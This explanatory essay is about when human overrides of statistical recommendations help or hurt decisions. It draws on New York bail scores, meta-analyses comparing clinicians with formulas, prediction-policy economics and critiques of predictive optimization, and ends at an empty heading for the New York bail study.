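# When human discretion makes decisions worse: prediction-focused and judgement-focused decisions

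## What it means to override a model

Many organisations give staff a statistical forecast and a suggested action for each case, but let them act differently if they see reason to. Courts work this way in deciding whom to release before trial, as do some lenders in deciding who gets a loan. Psychologists first asked whether people improve on such forecasts when clerks still worked out the formulas by hand, and economists, lawyers and computer scientists now ask the same question about software.

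In New York City, a judge has the final say on pretrial release at arraignment, the defendant's first court hearing. Before the hearing, staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interview the defendant and calculate a score. The agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) explains the calculation. Everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points on eight factors, which cover missed court dates, convictions, pending cases, housing and whether the person has a phone. A man charged with a nonviolent felony, for example, might lose three points for a warrant a court issued for him three years ago, three for another pending case, and two for having spent less than three years in total at his last two addresses, leaving him with 17. Of every 100 past defendants with scores like his, 72 came to all their court dates, and the agency recommends releasing him on his own promise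 to return. The judge sees the score and the recommendation but doesn't have to follow either.

Suppose the judge sets bail that the man cannot pay. The judge may have noticed something that the points table leaves out, or may have put too much weight on the old warrant, which the score already counts. Nobody can tell which from one case, but thousands of cases can show whether a court that lets its judges depart from the recommendation decides better or worse than one that follows it every time.

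### The terms

A model is any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction. New York's table fits on one page, while a modern AI system may contain billions of numbers that no one can interpret just by reading them. Findings about simple models may not hold for complex ones, or vice versa.

A recommendation is the action that follows from a prediction once somebody has set a cut-off. If the man with 17 points had faced a violent felony charge, his score and his predicted chance of returning would have been the same, but the agency would have told the judge to "consider all options". *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) explains that the recommendation system is built on the assumption that judges will want a higher likelihood of return before they release someone accused of violence. It adds that people facing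 violent felony charges in fact return more often than others. The stricter cut-off therefore reflects a view about what risk a court should take. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, also treats the choice of a cut-off as a question of values that data cannot settle.

Recommendations can also move people when predictions stay put. Kentucky's judges already knew each defendant's risk category when, in 2011, the legislature began recommending release without money bail for low and moderate risks. For defendants just below the cut-off, such releases rose by half, according to research by the economist Alex Albright that McKay (2025) describes in *Who decides?*

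Discretion is permission to decide differently from a recommendation, and an override is a single decision that does so. A judge can have complete discretion and never override a recommendation. New York's judges often do override. They released on recognizance, meaning without bail or supervision, only about half of the nonviolent-felony defendants for whom the agency had recommended it. Goh and colleagues could not establish whether the judges had consulted the recommendation, but these decisions still count as overrides because the definition used here doesn't depend on the judge's reasons. When the advice is to consider all options, there is no specific recommendation to override.

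A payoff is how good or bad an action turns out to be, given what happens. If the judge releases the man and he returns, the court has what it wanted with little harm done. If he stays away, the case stalls. If the judge holds him although he would have returned, he loses his liberty, and possibly his job, for nothing. McKay describes Keith White, a Kentucky defendant who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500. A score of 17 gives the chance of each outcome, but not how bad a stalled case is compared with 83 days in jail.

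Beyond the recorded facts, a person brings private information and noise to a case. Private information is facts available to the person but not to the model, such as a sister in the courtroom offering to drive the defendant to every hearing. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency reminds judges that a case may have additional factors pointing either way. Noise is variation in decisions that is unrelated to the merits of the case, such as variation caused by a judge's tiredness.

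Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a model's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is private information and ε is noise. The private information is useful and the noise is harmful. The judge may also combine the shared facts less well than the model, since g and f are different functions. In practice, U and ε are hard to tell apart. The review lists expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under ε, yet a bowed head could be either. A judge who responds to it will probably feel perceptive in both cases, but it is information only if defendants who bow their heads return to court more often. Otherwise, the judge is adding noise.

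Noise is easiest to see when similar people get different decisions. Among nonviolent-felony defendants whom the agency recommended for release, judges released 72 per cent in the Bronx and around 40 per cent in Manhattan. Goh and colleagues found that Bronx judges were still more likely to follow the recommendation after controlling for charges, criminal history and demographics. Some of that gap may reflect a settled local preference for leniency, but a defendant's borough has no bearing on the merits of the case.

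### Decisions about facts and decisions about values

A decision is prediction-focused when the people concerned agree on the payoffs, so that its quality depends mainly on how well someone forecasts an outcome. Bail decisions in New York come close. State law requires judges to choose the conditions needed to make sure the defendant returns to court, and forbids them to set bail because they think the defendant is dangerous. A judge who is better at predicting who will return therefore makes better bail decisions.

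A decision is judgement-focused when the main difficulty is working out or weighing the payoffs. Sentencing after a conviction is an example. Two judges who agree on how likely an offender is to commit another crime might still choose different sentences, because one cares more about what the offender deserves and the other about deterring people like him.

Most real decisions involve both prediction and judgement. A criminal sentence depends partly on a forecast of reoffending. Bail decisions involve value judgements even when the stated aim is to secure court attendance. Someone has to decide how many needless detentions are worth one avoided absence, and New York's statute also requires judges to consider a long list of factors, some of which may have no measurable connection with attendance. Since 2022, judges there have had to consider in every case whether the allegations involve serious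 harm. A judge who detains a defendant on that ground may be forecasting attendance poorly, or may be acting on a concern that the legislature included and the score's designers left out.

The case against discretion is strongest when a decision depends mainly on prediction, because an override can then be justified only if it corrects a mistaken forecast, and researchers can check whether it did.

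### People against formulas

Researchers have compared human judgement with formal prediction for nearly a century. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to a study of parole in Illinois, which the state's parole board published in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 offenders to count how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

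In a 1943 study, college counsellors had much more information about each student than the formula they were compared with. They forecast first-year grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used one aptitude score and the student's school grades. It was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" meant that a person combined the facts in their head, and "statistical" meant that a formula did. The formula did as well or better in every study but one, which Meehl scored for the clinicians and a later critic showed to be a tie. The book was about how to combine facts, regardless of who had collected them. In one early study of shock treatment for schizophrenia, psychiatrists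 supplied many of the ratings used in the formula, some of them highly interpretive. The formula identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists' own prognoses identified 52 per cent.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found that the formula doesn't have to be very good. Dawes and others showed that a simple sum of the relevant factors predicts well even with equal weights, and Grove and Meehl report that randomly scrambled weights also do remarkably well. Choosing relevant factors and counting each in the right direction matter most. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), a review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, includes Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions. Its formula correlated 0.40 with students' later success, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, while the admissions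 committee's ratings correlated 0.19, though on only 23 students.

If rough weights are good enough, the formula's advantage cannot come from precise weighting. Much of it seems to come from consistency. Kuncel and colleagues describe a 1970 finding that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements predicts better than the expert does. The formula applies the expert's general policy consistently from case to case, while the expert wavers.

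Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, later measured the advantage of formulas over people. The largest, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, ranging from medical diagnosis to business failure. It found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies (47 per cent) that favoured the formula, 64 that were roughly level and 8 (6 per cent) that favoured people. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of forecasts correct. Other ways of analysing the same studies raised the share favouring people to as much as 16 per cent.

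In nearly half the studies, people forecast about as well as the formula, which is easy to miss in the headline result. But people had more information than the formula in most of the studies and less in none, so they should have done better than tie. The eight studies in which people did better had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify an area of expertise where people have the advantage. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favour because a formula is usually cheaper to run, which is a fair argument about cost but not about accuracy.

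A 2006 meta-analysis aimed at counselling psychologists found a similar gain in accuracy for statistical methods, 13 per cent, from 48 results in its most stringent set of studies. Kuncel and colleagues then analysed 17 studies of hiring and admissions, covering 25 samples. The correlation with job performance was 0.44 for formulas' predictions and 0.28 for people's. The figures were 0.58 and 0.48 for college grades, and 0.31 and 0.16 for performance in training. The advantage was smaller for promotion at work (0.42 against 0.36) and for academic outcomes other than grades (0.47 against 0.46). A formula always looks best on the data used to build it, and under the strictest correction for this the advantage disappeared for two of the five kinds of outcome. People predicted better than formulas in one of the 25 comparisons, where teachers rated 38 students.

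The main dissent comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded, from a limited set of studies, that such rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgement. Usually one missed fewer cases of disease and the other raised fewer false alarms, so which did better depends on the payoffs, meaning how bad each kind of error is.

### What the comparisons leave out

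Nearly all of this evidence compares a person working alone with a formula working alone. The judge in New York instead sees the formula's answer first and departs from it in some cases.

Grove and Meehl dismissed the reply that practitioners "use both" methods. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that the applicant will do badly, the school must still admit or reject the applicant. Grove and Meehl are right that the school has to follow one prediction over the other, but that doesn't mean it should always follow the formula, because a committee that has seen the formula's forecast may pick its disagreements with care. Meehl allowed that a rare and decisive fact, such as a broken leg, could justify setting a formula aside.

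A committee's record of deciding alone does not show whether its overrides will improve a formula's results. Suppose a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and a committee working alone is right in 600. The committee then sees the formula's answers and overrides 50 of them. The total rises to 710 if the committee is right in 30 of those 50 cases and falls to 690 if it is right in 20, and either is possible given its solo score of 600.

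Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions: how well a model predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and what happens to decisions when people receive its output as advice. A model can predict better than judges and still have no effect in court if the judges disregard it. The medical review also warns that rules tested on their own may perform differently when doctors use them to support their decisions.

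The evidence is also old. The formulas were mostly points tables and regressions, and the search for the 2013 review ended in 2008, so none of these meta-analyses tested anything like a current AI system. The evidence still applies fairly well to the simple scoring tools that many courts use. For a stronger model, it does not show how large the advantage would be or how much a person's extra knowledge would add.

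In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) say the key open question is whether a person and an algorithm together can decide more accurately than the algorithm alone. Averaging across people may hide the answer. In the city they studied, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better.

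## Deciding whether the outcome turns on prediction

An override can be a forecasting mistake only if the decision depended on a forecast. Economists have a fairly precise way to identify such decisions.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) begins with two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is, whatever causes it.

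In their notation, Y is the outcome (rain), X₀ is the action, and π(X₀, Y) is the payoff. To ask whether a little more of the action is worthwhile is to ask how the payoff changes as X₀ changes:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term, ∂π/∂X₀, is the direct effect of the action on the payoff with the outcome held fixed. For example, an umbrella keeps its owner dry in a given amount of rain. The value of this effect depends on Y, since an umbrella is only a nuisance on a dry day, so estimating this term requires predicting Y. Kleinberg and colleagues label it "prediction". The rest of the equation is the indirect effect, which is how far the action changes the outcome, ∂Y/∂X₀, multiplied by how much a change in the outcome is worth, ∂π/∂Y. They label this product "causation".

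For the umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero because carrying one doesn't change the weather, so the causation part disappears. For the rain dance, if we ignore the dancers' fee, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero because dancing could help the farmer only by bringing rain, so only the causation part remains.

Most real actions are yes-or-no choices, so the derivative becomes a comparison between acting and not acting. Suppose the nuisance of carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1 point and staying dry in the rain is worth 5. Carrying it is worthwhile when five times the chance of rain is more than 1, so when the chance is above 20 per cent. That cut-off depends only on the values given to nuisance and staying dry. Someone who minds getting wet twice as much should carry an umbrella when the chance is above 10 per cent, even if they fully agree with the forecaster.

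A forecast used in this way has to be accurate, but it doesn't have to explain the outcome. A falling barometer helps predict rain, although it doesn't cause it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that machine learning therefore suits these forecasts better than ordinary regression, which aims for an unbiased estimate of each factor's effect. If a regression estimates one effect at 4, give or take 10, shrinking that estimate towards zero will probably improve the forecast, and machine-learning methods use the data to set the amount of shrinkage.

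The paper examines which statistical tools suit which policy problems, and assumes that the decision-maker already knows the payoff function. It offers no theory of staff who override a model, so a conclusion about discretion needs a further argument. Suppose that a judge and a model's designers share the same payoffs, and that the action doesn't affect the outcome. The payoffs and the forecast then determine the best action. If the judge departs from the recommendation, the judge either has a different forecast or has made a mistake. The override helps only if the judge's forecast falls on the right side of the cut-off and the model's doesn't. If the judge and the designers have different payoffs, this argument doesn't apply, because the judge may accept the forecast and still want a different outcome.

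### Hip and knee replacements

The paper's main example is surgery for arthritis. Each year about 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, have a joint replaced, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to enjoy the result. Kleinberg and colleagues count an operation as futile if the patient dies between one and twelve months afterwards. They exclude deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused them, which would make causation part of the problem again.

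Their sample from 2010 contained 98,090 operations, about a fifth of the national total. They fitted a model to two-thirds of these, using 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Wasted operations were concentrated among patients the model could identify beforehand. They look rare in the overall figures because only 4.2 per cent of patients died in the eleven-month window, roughly the normal annual death rate for people on Medicare. For the riskiest 1 per cent, the paper's text gives a death rate of 56 per cent and its table gives 43.5 per cent. The lower figure is probably right, because the text also gives this group's share of all futile operations as 10 per cent, which fits a death rate of 43.5 per cent but not 56.

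Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated taking operations away from the riskiest patients and giving them to people who met Medicare's guidelines but had not had surgery, starting with those of middling risk. Across the whole of Medicare, reallocating operations from the riskiest 10 per cent would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who, by the paper's count, would have lived, or about 3.7 for each futile operation averted. The paper gives the number postponed only for that cut-off, but the numbers for the other cut-offs can be worked out by subtraction.

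| Riskiest patients replaced | Futile operations averted | Other patients postponed | Postponed for each one averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,984 | about 2,900 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 8,061 | about 16,500 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10,512 | 38,533 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 12,317 | about 85,800 | 7.0 |

Each extension postpones more non-futile operations for every futile one it averts than the last did. Going from 5 to 10 per cent averts 2,451 more futile operations and postpones about 22,000 more that would not have been futile, or about nine for each futile operation averted.

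The forecast is not enough to choose a row, because someone also has to decide how bad a futile operation is compared with a postponed one. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that an algorithm's designers should decide this for patients. Some people would accept a high risk of dying within the year for the chance to walk without pain. Others recover slowly or survive with severe complications, so living for twelve months is only a rough sign that surgery was worth it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also object that the forecast would be wrong for about 80 per cent of the patients who lost their operations.

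That last objection leaves out the patients who gain from the swap. For every patient who waits, another eligible patient gets an operation and is much more likely to live long enough to benefit. If one survivor's relief counts as much as another's, the swap is a clear gain. Kleinberg and colleagues offer some support for weighing them equally, since they found that signs of how badly patients needed surgery, such as physiotherapy and visits for joint pain, varied little with predicted risk. But people can accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether a surgeon may take an operation from a sick patient and give it to a healthier one.

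Kleinberg and colleagues also take the example as evidence that doctors predict poorly. Surgeons who predicted well but operated too often for the money would have operated on low-risk patients before riskier ones. Instead, some very risky patients had surgery while many safer ones did not. Some of the riskiest operations may have been for fractures, though, where the surgeon had little choice.

### Working out the payoffs

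In the umbrella problem, the decision-maker knows the payoffs without having to work them out. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) drop that assumption in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They use "judgement" to mean the work of finding out what the payoffs are, which takes time and effort. A bank knows that it wants to approve legitimate card payments and refuse fraudulent ones. When it is unsure whether a payment is legitimate, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. A scan might show a one-in-three chance that a liver mass is malignant, but someone still has to weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer.

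The model has a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky action, which pays either R (more than S) or r (less than S). The world can be in one of two states. The decision-maker doesn't know what the risky action pays in either state, only that the chance of R is v in each. A prediction reveals which state the world is in, and judgement reveals what the risky action pays in a given state.

Suppose that S is 6, R is 10, r is 0, v is one half and the two states are equally likely. With neither prediction nor judgement, the decision-maker takes the safe action and gets 6, because the risky action pays only 5 on average. A perfect prediction alone doesn't change this, because the risky action still has an even chance of paying 10 or nothing in the state she knows has occurred. With free judgement alone, her average rises to 7, because a quarter of the time she discovers that the risky action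 pays 10 in both states and takes it. With both, she takes the risky action whenever it pays 10 in the state that has occurred, which is half the time. Her average is then 8, so prediction adds 1 point when she also has judgement.

Economists call two things complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Prediction and judgement can become substitutes once judgement takes time, although they look like complements here. Suppose each period of thought succeeds with probability λ, and a payoff next period is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Agrawal and colleagues combine these into a measure of the quality of judgement, λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ), which reaches 1 when thinking is instant. With the numbers above, a prediction is worthless while the quality is below 0.75, because thinking takes too long to be worth the wait. Its value then rises to about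 1.17 points at a quality of 0.94. Above that level, the decision-maker thinks fast enough to work out the payoffs in both states without a prediction. Faster thinking then helps her more when she has no prediction, because she has twice as much to work out, so the value of the prediction falls back to 1 point.

Prediction and judgement are complements when judgement is fairly hard and substitutes when it is very easy. The chapter concludes that they are generally complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", which is true at the bottom of the range but leaves out what happens at the top.

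*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a companion paper, distinguishes the ability to spot hidden opportunities from the ability to spot hidden costs. Without a forecast, a cautious person chooses the safe option unless they notice a hidden opportunity. With a favourable forecast, they take the risk unless they notice a hidden cost. Better prediction therefore makes people who spot hidden costs more valuable and people who spot hidden opportunities less valuable. By this reasoning, a loan officer who receives a favourable forecast should mostly look for drawbacks that the forecast doesn't cover. The paper also shows that someone with limited attention may do best to leave some cases entirely to the machine, even though their input would improve those decisions, so that they can concentrate on cases where judgement matters more.

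Once someone has worked out a payoff, an organisation can build it into a cut-off and use it thousands of times. A decision can then involve a difficult question of value without each member of staff needing to answer it again. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle common situations, where people already know the best action, and very rare ones, where nobody can do better than a default. People would think through the cases in between.

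Both papers assume that only people can work out payoffs. That was truer in 2018 than it is today, because AI systems can now argue about values at length. Being able to settle the payoffs is different from having the authority to settle them.

### Four questions to ask

The two frameworks, and the objections to them, suggest four questions about any decision:

1. Do the people concerned agree on the payoffs?
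2. Does the action leave the predicted outcome unchanged, or at least change it in a way that everyone already knows?
3. Is the recorded outcome the one that matters?
4. Will people go on behaving as before once they know the rule?

The more often the answer is yes, the more prediction-focused the decision is.

An organisation can check whether its experienced staff agree on what they want by giving them the same cases with the same probabilities attached and asking what they would do. If they now mostly agree, their earlier disagreements were about forecasts. If they don't, they want different things, and a better model won't resolve their disagreement.

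Critics of the umbrella framework have focused on the effect of the action. In *Beyond prediction using big data for policy problems* (*Science*, 2017), Athey warned of several gaps between making a prediction and making a decision. In *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2019), she uses hotels to explain the difference between prediction and causation. High prices predict full hotels because hotels raise their prices as they fill up. A competitor can use that pattern to estimate how many rooms are taken, but a manager could not fill rooms by raising prices.

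An organisation can make the same mistake when it helps the people at highest risk. Athey accepts that someone who will almost certainly die soon should not have a hip replaced, but points out that being at risk is different from being likely to benefit. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, express the difference as two rules for choosing whom to help. One uses a person's risk, which is their expected outcome without help, Y(0). The other uses the expected benefit of help, Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with help. The rules choose the same people only if those at greatest risk also gain the most.

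The people at highest risk of a bad outcome are often not the ones who benefit most from help. An American programme scored unemployed people on how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. Research by Black and colleagues in 2003, which Liu and colleagues discuss, improved the forecasts but found that they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to drop out because he plans to move to another city. Extra support will do less for him than for a student who is failing.

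Past interventions can also distort a forecast. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely than others to be readmitted. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital had relied on the forecast and stopped sending them there, it would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

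Bail doesn't strictly meet the umbrella condition either, since jailing a defendant changes whether he can miss court. But that effect is already known, so the judge only needs to predict whether the defendant would return if released, and the judge's decision doesn't change that. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that prediction can be enough when the decision-maker already understands how the action works. Their example is a Los Angeles County programme that offers cash to people at risk of losing their homes. If the money is extremely effective at preventing homelessness, the county only needs to find the people who would become homeless without it.

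Organisations can only train a model to predict what they have recorded, so it matters whether their records capture the outcome they care about. The health company Optum sold a tool that picked patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Costs were a poor guide to need, partly because people have unequal access to care. Wang and colleagues found similar substitutions elsewhere, such as using re-arrest to measure the risk that a released defendant poses. If police watch some groups more closely than others, a model can get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting crime, and a judge who overrides it may be responding to something the records miss. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for organisations to answer about whether a predictive task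 is justified. It draws on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether a measure captures what it stands for.

### When accurate verdicts give bad incentives

People may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. Sometimes this only makes the model's predictions less accurate, as when job applicants copy keywords from an advertisement into their CVs. But a rule can also encourage behaviour that does real harm. One proposal for allocating donor kidneys would have favoured the patients who would gain the most extra years of life from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting one, so people would have had less incentive to look after their kidneys. According to Wang and colleagues, that was one reason the proposal failed.

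Criminal trials are a harder case, because convicting people based only on their probability of guilt can destroy the incentive to obey the law. *Machine Learning and Deterrence* (Chen and Sigstad, 2022) considers an algorithm that estimates each defendant's probability of guilt perfectly, given the available data, and a court that convicts whenever the probability is above a cut-off, k. No other rule would lead to both fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals. If convicting one innocent person is as bad as freeing ten guilty ones, k should be about 0.91.

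The problem is that the algorithm combines evidence, which depends on whether the person committed the crime, with fixed characteristics such as gender or social status, which do not. Let p be the share of people with a given set of characteristics who are guilty. Let s be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier it is to appear if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. The court convicts when

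s > ((1 − p)/p) × (k/(1 − k))

With k at 0.91, the second fraction is about 10. In a group where one person in 1,000 is guilty, the court needs evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent, so members can break the law with little fear of conviction. In a group where 95 per cent are guilty, the court will convict even on evidence that is nearly twice as likely if the defendant is innocent, so members gain little by obeying the law. The court makes as few mistakes as it can about past conduct, but gives both groups weak reasons to behave well in future.

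Chen and Sigstad's result is theoretical, and they had planned but not yet run their test on Brazilian labour lawsuits. The result also applies to a human judge who convicts on a best guess using everything known about the defendant. American rules of evidence already restrict that kind of reasoning by excluding most evidence of bad character. The remedy in the model is to go by the strength of the evidence and ignore fixed characteristics, but an algorithm can't work out which is which from ordinary data, so people have to label at least some of the information. Chen and Sigstad note that deterrence is not the main goal in bail decisions, so their argument is weaker there.

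### Five decisions compared

In the table below, "yes" always counts towards treating a decision as prediction-focused.

| Decision | Agreed payoffs? | Effect of the action absent or known? | Right outcome on record? | Behaviour unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in New York | Mostly | Yes for release or jail, no for supervision | Yes, missed court dates | Mostly |
| Sentencing | No | No | Partly | No |
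| Hiring for a single task | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the task is easy to count | Partly |
| College admissions | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child protection screening | Partly | No | No | No |

Bail is most like the decision to carry an umbrella, which depends on a forecast, when the judge is choosing between release and jail. Many courts also offer supervised release, which ranges from an electronic tag to help from a counsellor, and a forecast of who will miss court does not show whom supervision would help. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used a chart that recommended supervision based on risk scores. Liu and colleagues present estimates in which supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more for riskier defendants, but the effect also differed considerably by race and was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants. Assigning supervision by risk score would therefore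 miss some of the people it helps most. Liu and colleagues call for more analysis before anyone draws policy conclusions from these estimates. A court that focuses on forecasts can also overlook cheaper remedies, such as simple reminders, which reduce missed court dates according to research cited by Wang and colleagues.

Sentencing meets almost none of the conditions for treating a decision as a prediction problem. Judges disagree about what punishment is for, a prison term changes the life of the person who serves it, and one of its purposes is to change other people's behaviour.

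Hiring for a single task looks much more like bail. A rejected applicant produces nothing for the firm, so the firm only has to predict how well each applicant would do if hired. But jobs that consist of one countable thing are hard to find. A firm might choose sales staff by predicted sales, but Wang and colleagues point out that sales figures leave out how staff treat customers and colleagues, and treating either group badly can hurt the firm's sales in the long run. If the task is narrow and somebody checks the quality, the count may cover nearly everything the employer cares about.

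Choosing which applicants a college should admit is harder than predicting their grades. The meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues showed that formulas predict grades better than people do. But a college may also want students who will contribute in other ways, or who have had few chances so far. The benefit of admitting one applicant may depend on who else enrolls. Applicants and their schools also adapt to whatever the college rewards.

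Child protection mixes prediction and judgement more than the other four. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool helps staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care, or whether someone will report the family again, within two years. Wang and colleagues describe several problems with this use. A high score brings closer scrutiny, which can itself make the county more likely to remove the child. The model can't distinguish a score that is high because of poverty, which material help could relieve, from one that is high because of abuse. Families who feel watched may also withdraw from people who could support them. Staff still have to choose which reports to follow up, and an estimate of danger is relevant to that choice even though it isn't enough to decide what to do for the family.

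### Whether anything passes

Wang and colleagues think almost no decision depends on prediction alone. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight important ones in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They raised seven objections, including unrecorded goals, unknown effects of the action and changes in behaviour, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They say they have come across no problem in which the decision-maker could find the best action without causal knowledge, and they want developers to bear the burden of justifying such systems.

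They are right that pure umbrella problems are rare. But a decision-maker who already knows the causal effect, as a judge knows how jail affects court attendance, can still face a problem that is mostly prediction. Their evidence shows that the objections apply widely, but not how much each one matters. Much of that evidence is partial, and some comes from related systems. They accept that their case against the joint-replacement proposal would be weaker if the proposal affected only the riskiest 1 per cent of patients.

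An objection to a model does not automatically favour discretion either. A judge deciding whether supervision would help a defendant has no better information than the model about what would happen without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and the alternatives they propose include simple published categories and lotteries among qualified applicants. They cite the first months of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, when supplies were short and officials gave priority by age, occupation and health instead of calculating a risk score for each person. The categories reflected forecasts of who was likely to die, but also a view that health workers deserved early protection for the risks they had taken. The public could understand and debate that choice, and officials did not have to make it again for each person.

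## Comparing people with the model on equal terms

A court might start comparing its judges' forecasts with a model's by counting mistakes. Between November 2008 and November 2013, New York City's judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants whose release they had to decide, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. If following a model led to a smaller share of released defendants missing court, the model would seem to forecast better than the judges.

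That conclusion could be wrong for three reasons. Nobody knows how the other 26.4 per cent would have behaved, because they were in jail. The figure would also fall if judges jailed more people, even at random. And judges may be trying to prevent more than missed court dates.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Computer scientists call a recorded outcome a label. Labels are selective when they exist only for the cases that past decision-makers chose. A bank must lend to people to find out whether they repay, and an employer must hire people to find out how well they work.

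Using released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved is risky if judges know things that the records leave out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of New York bail published in final form in 2018. Suppose that young defendants with a certain gang tattoo rarely return to court, that judges know this and jail all of them, and that the records don't mention tattoos. The young defendants who are released will all be people without the tattoo, so a researcher who relies on their behaviour will underestimate the danger of releasing those who have it.

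Judges do learn things that aren't recorded in the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares court data from Harris County, Texas, with the reasons that bail judges wrote down. One judge released a defendant on a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody elsewhere, which the data didn't show. In other cases, two crimes looked alike in the data, but the written reasons showed that one was much more brutal. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates that ignore such information may be badly biased.

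Kleinberg and colleagues say that the older comparisons in psychology largely ignored selective labels. A study of hiring, for example, may have performance figures only for the people the firm hired. The consistent advantage of formulas in those studies is therefore less certain than it looks.

In bail, though, outcomes are missing only when a judge jailed someone the court would have released under the model. If a judge released someone the court would have jailed under the model, the records show what that person did. A comparison can avoid the problem by keeping everyone the judges jailed in jail.

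### Telling strictness from skill

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. Judge A releases 800 and Judge B releases 600. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 800 | 600 |
| Released defendants who miss court | 120 | 72 |
| Judge's misconduct rate | 15% | 12% |
| Model's misconduct rate with the same number released | 14% | 8% |
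| Difference | 1 point | 4 points |

Judge B's misconduct rate is lower than Judge A's because B is stricter, so it does not show that B is the better forecaster. B's 12 per cent is also lower than the model's 14 per cent, but the model's figure is for 800 releases and B releases only 600 people. Releasing 800 means including riskier defendants. With 600 released, the model's rate is 8 per cent. When each judge is compared with the model at the same number of releases, A is much closer to it than B is.

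A same-rate comparison removes the effect of strictness by having the person and the model select the same share of cases. For judge j, it is

Gap = mⱼ − m*(rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the share of defendants whom the judge releases, mⱼ is the share of those released who miss court, and m*(rⱼ) is the share who would miss court if the court released the same proportion of defendants in the model's order, starting with the safest. A positive gap means that the judge does worse than the model. A negative gap means that the judge's private information is worth more than whatever the judge loses through noise and poor weighing of the recorded facts.

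Judge B's gap of 4 points amounts to 24 missed court dates, which the court could have avoided without jailing more people. Alternatively, the court could have accepted the same 72 missed dates and released more people. When the model ranks defendants by risk, the safest 600 miss 48 dates and the next 200 miss 64, so the court could have released at least 75 more people before reaching 72 missed dates.

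This calculation is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants. It also requires a value for m*(rⱼ), which depends on how defendants, including some the judge jailed, would behave if released.

### The New York bail study

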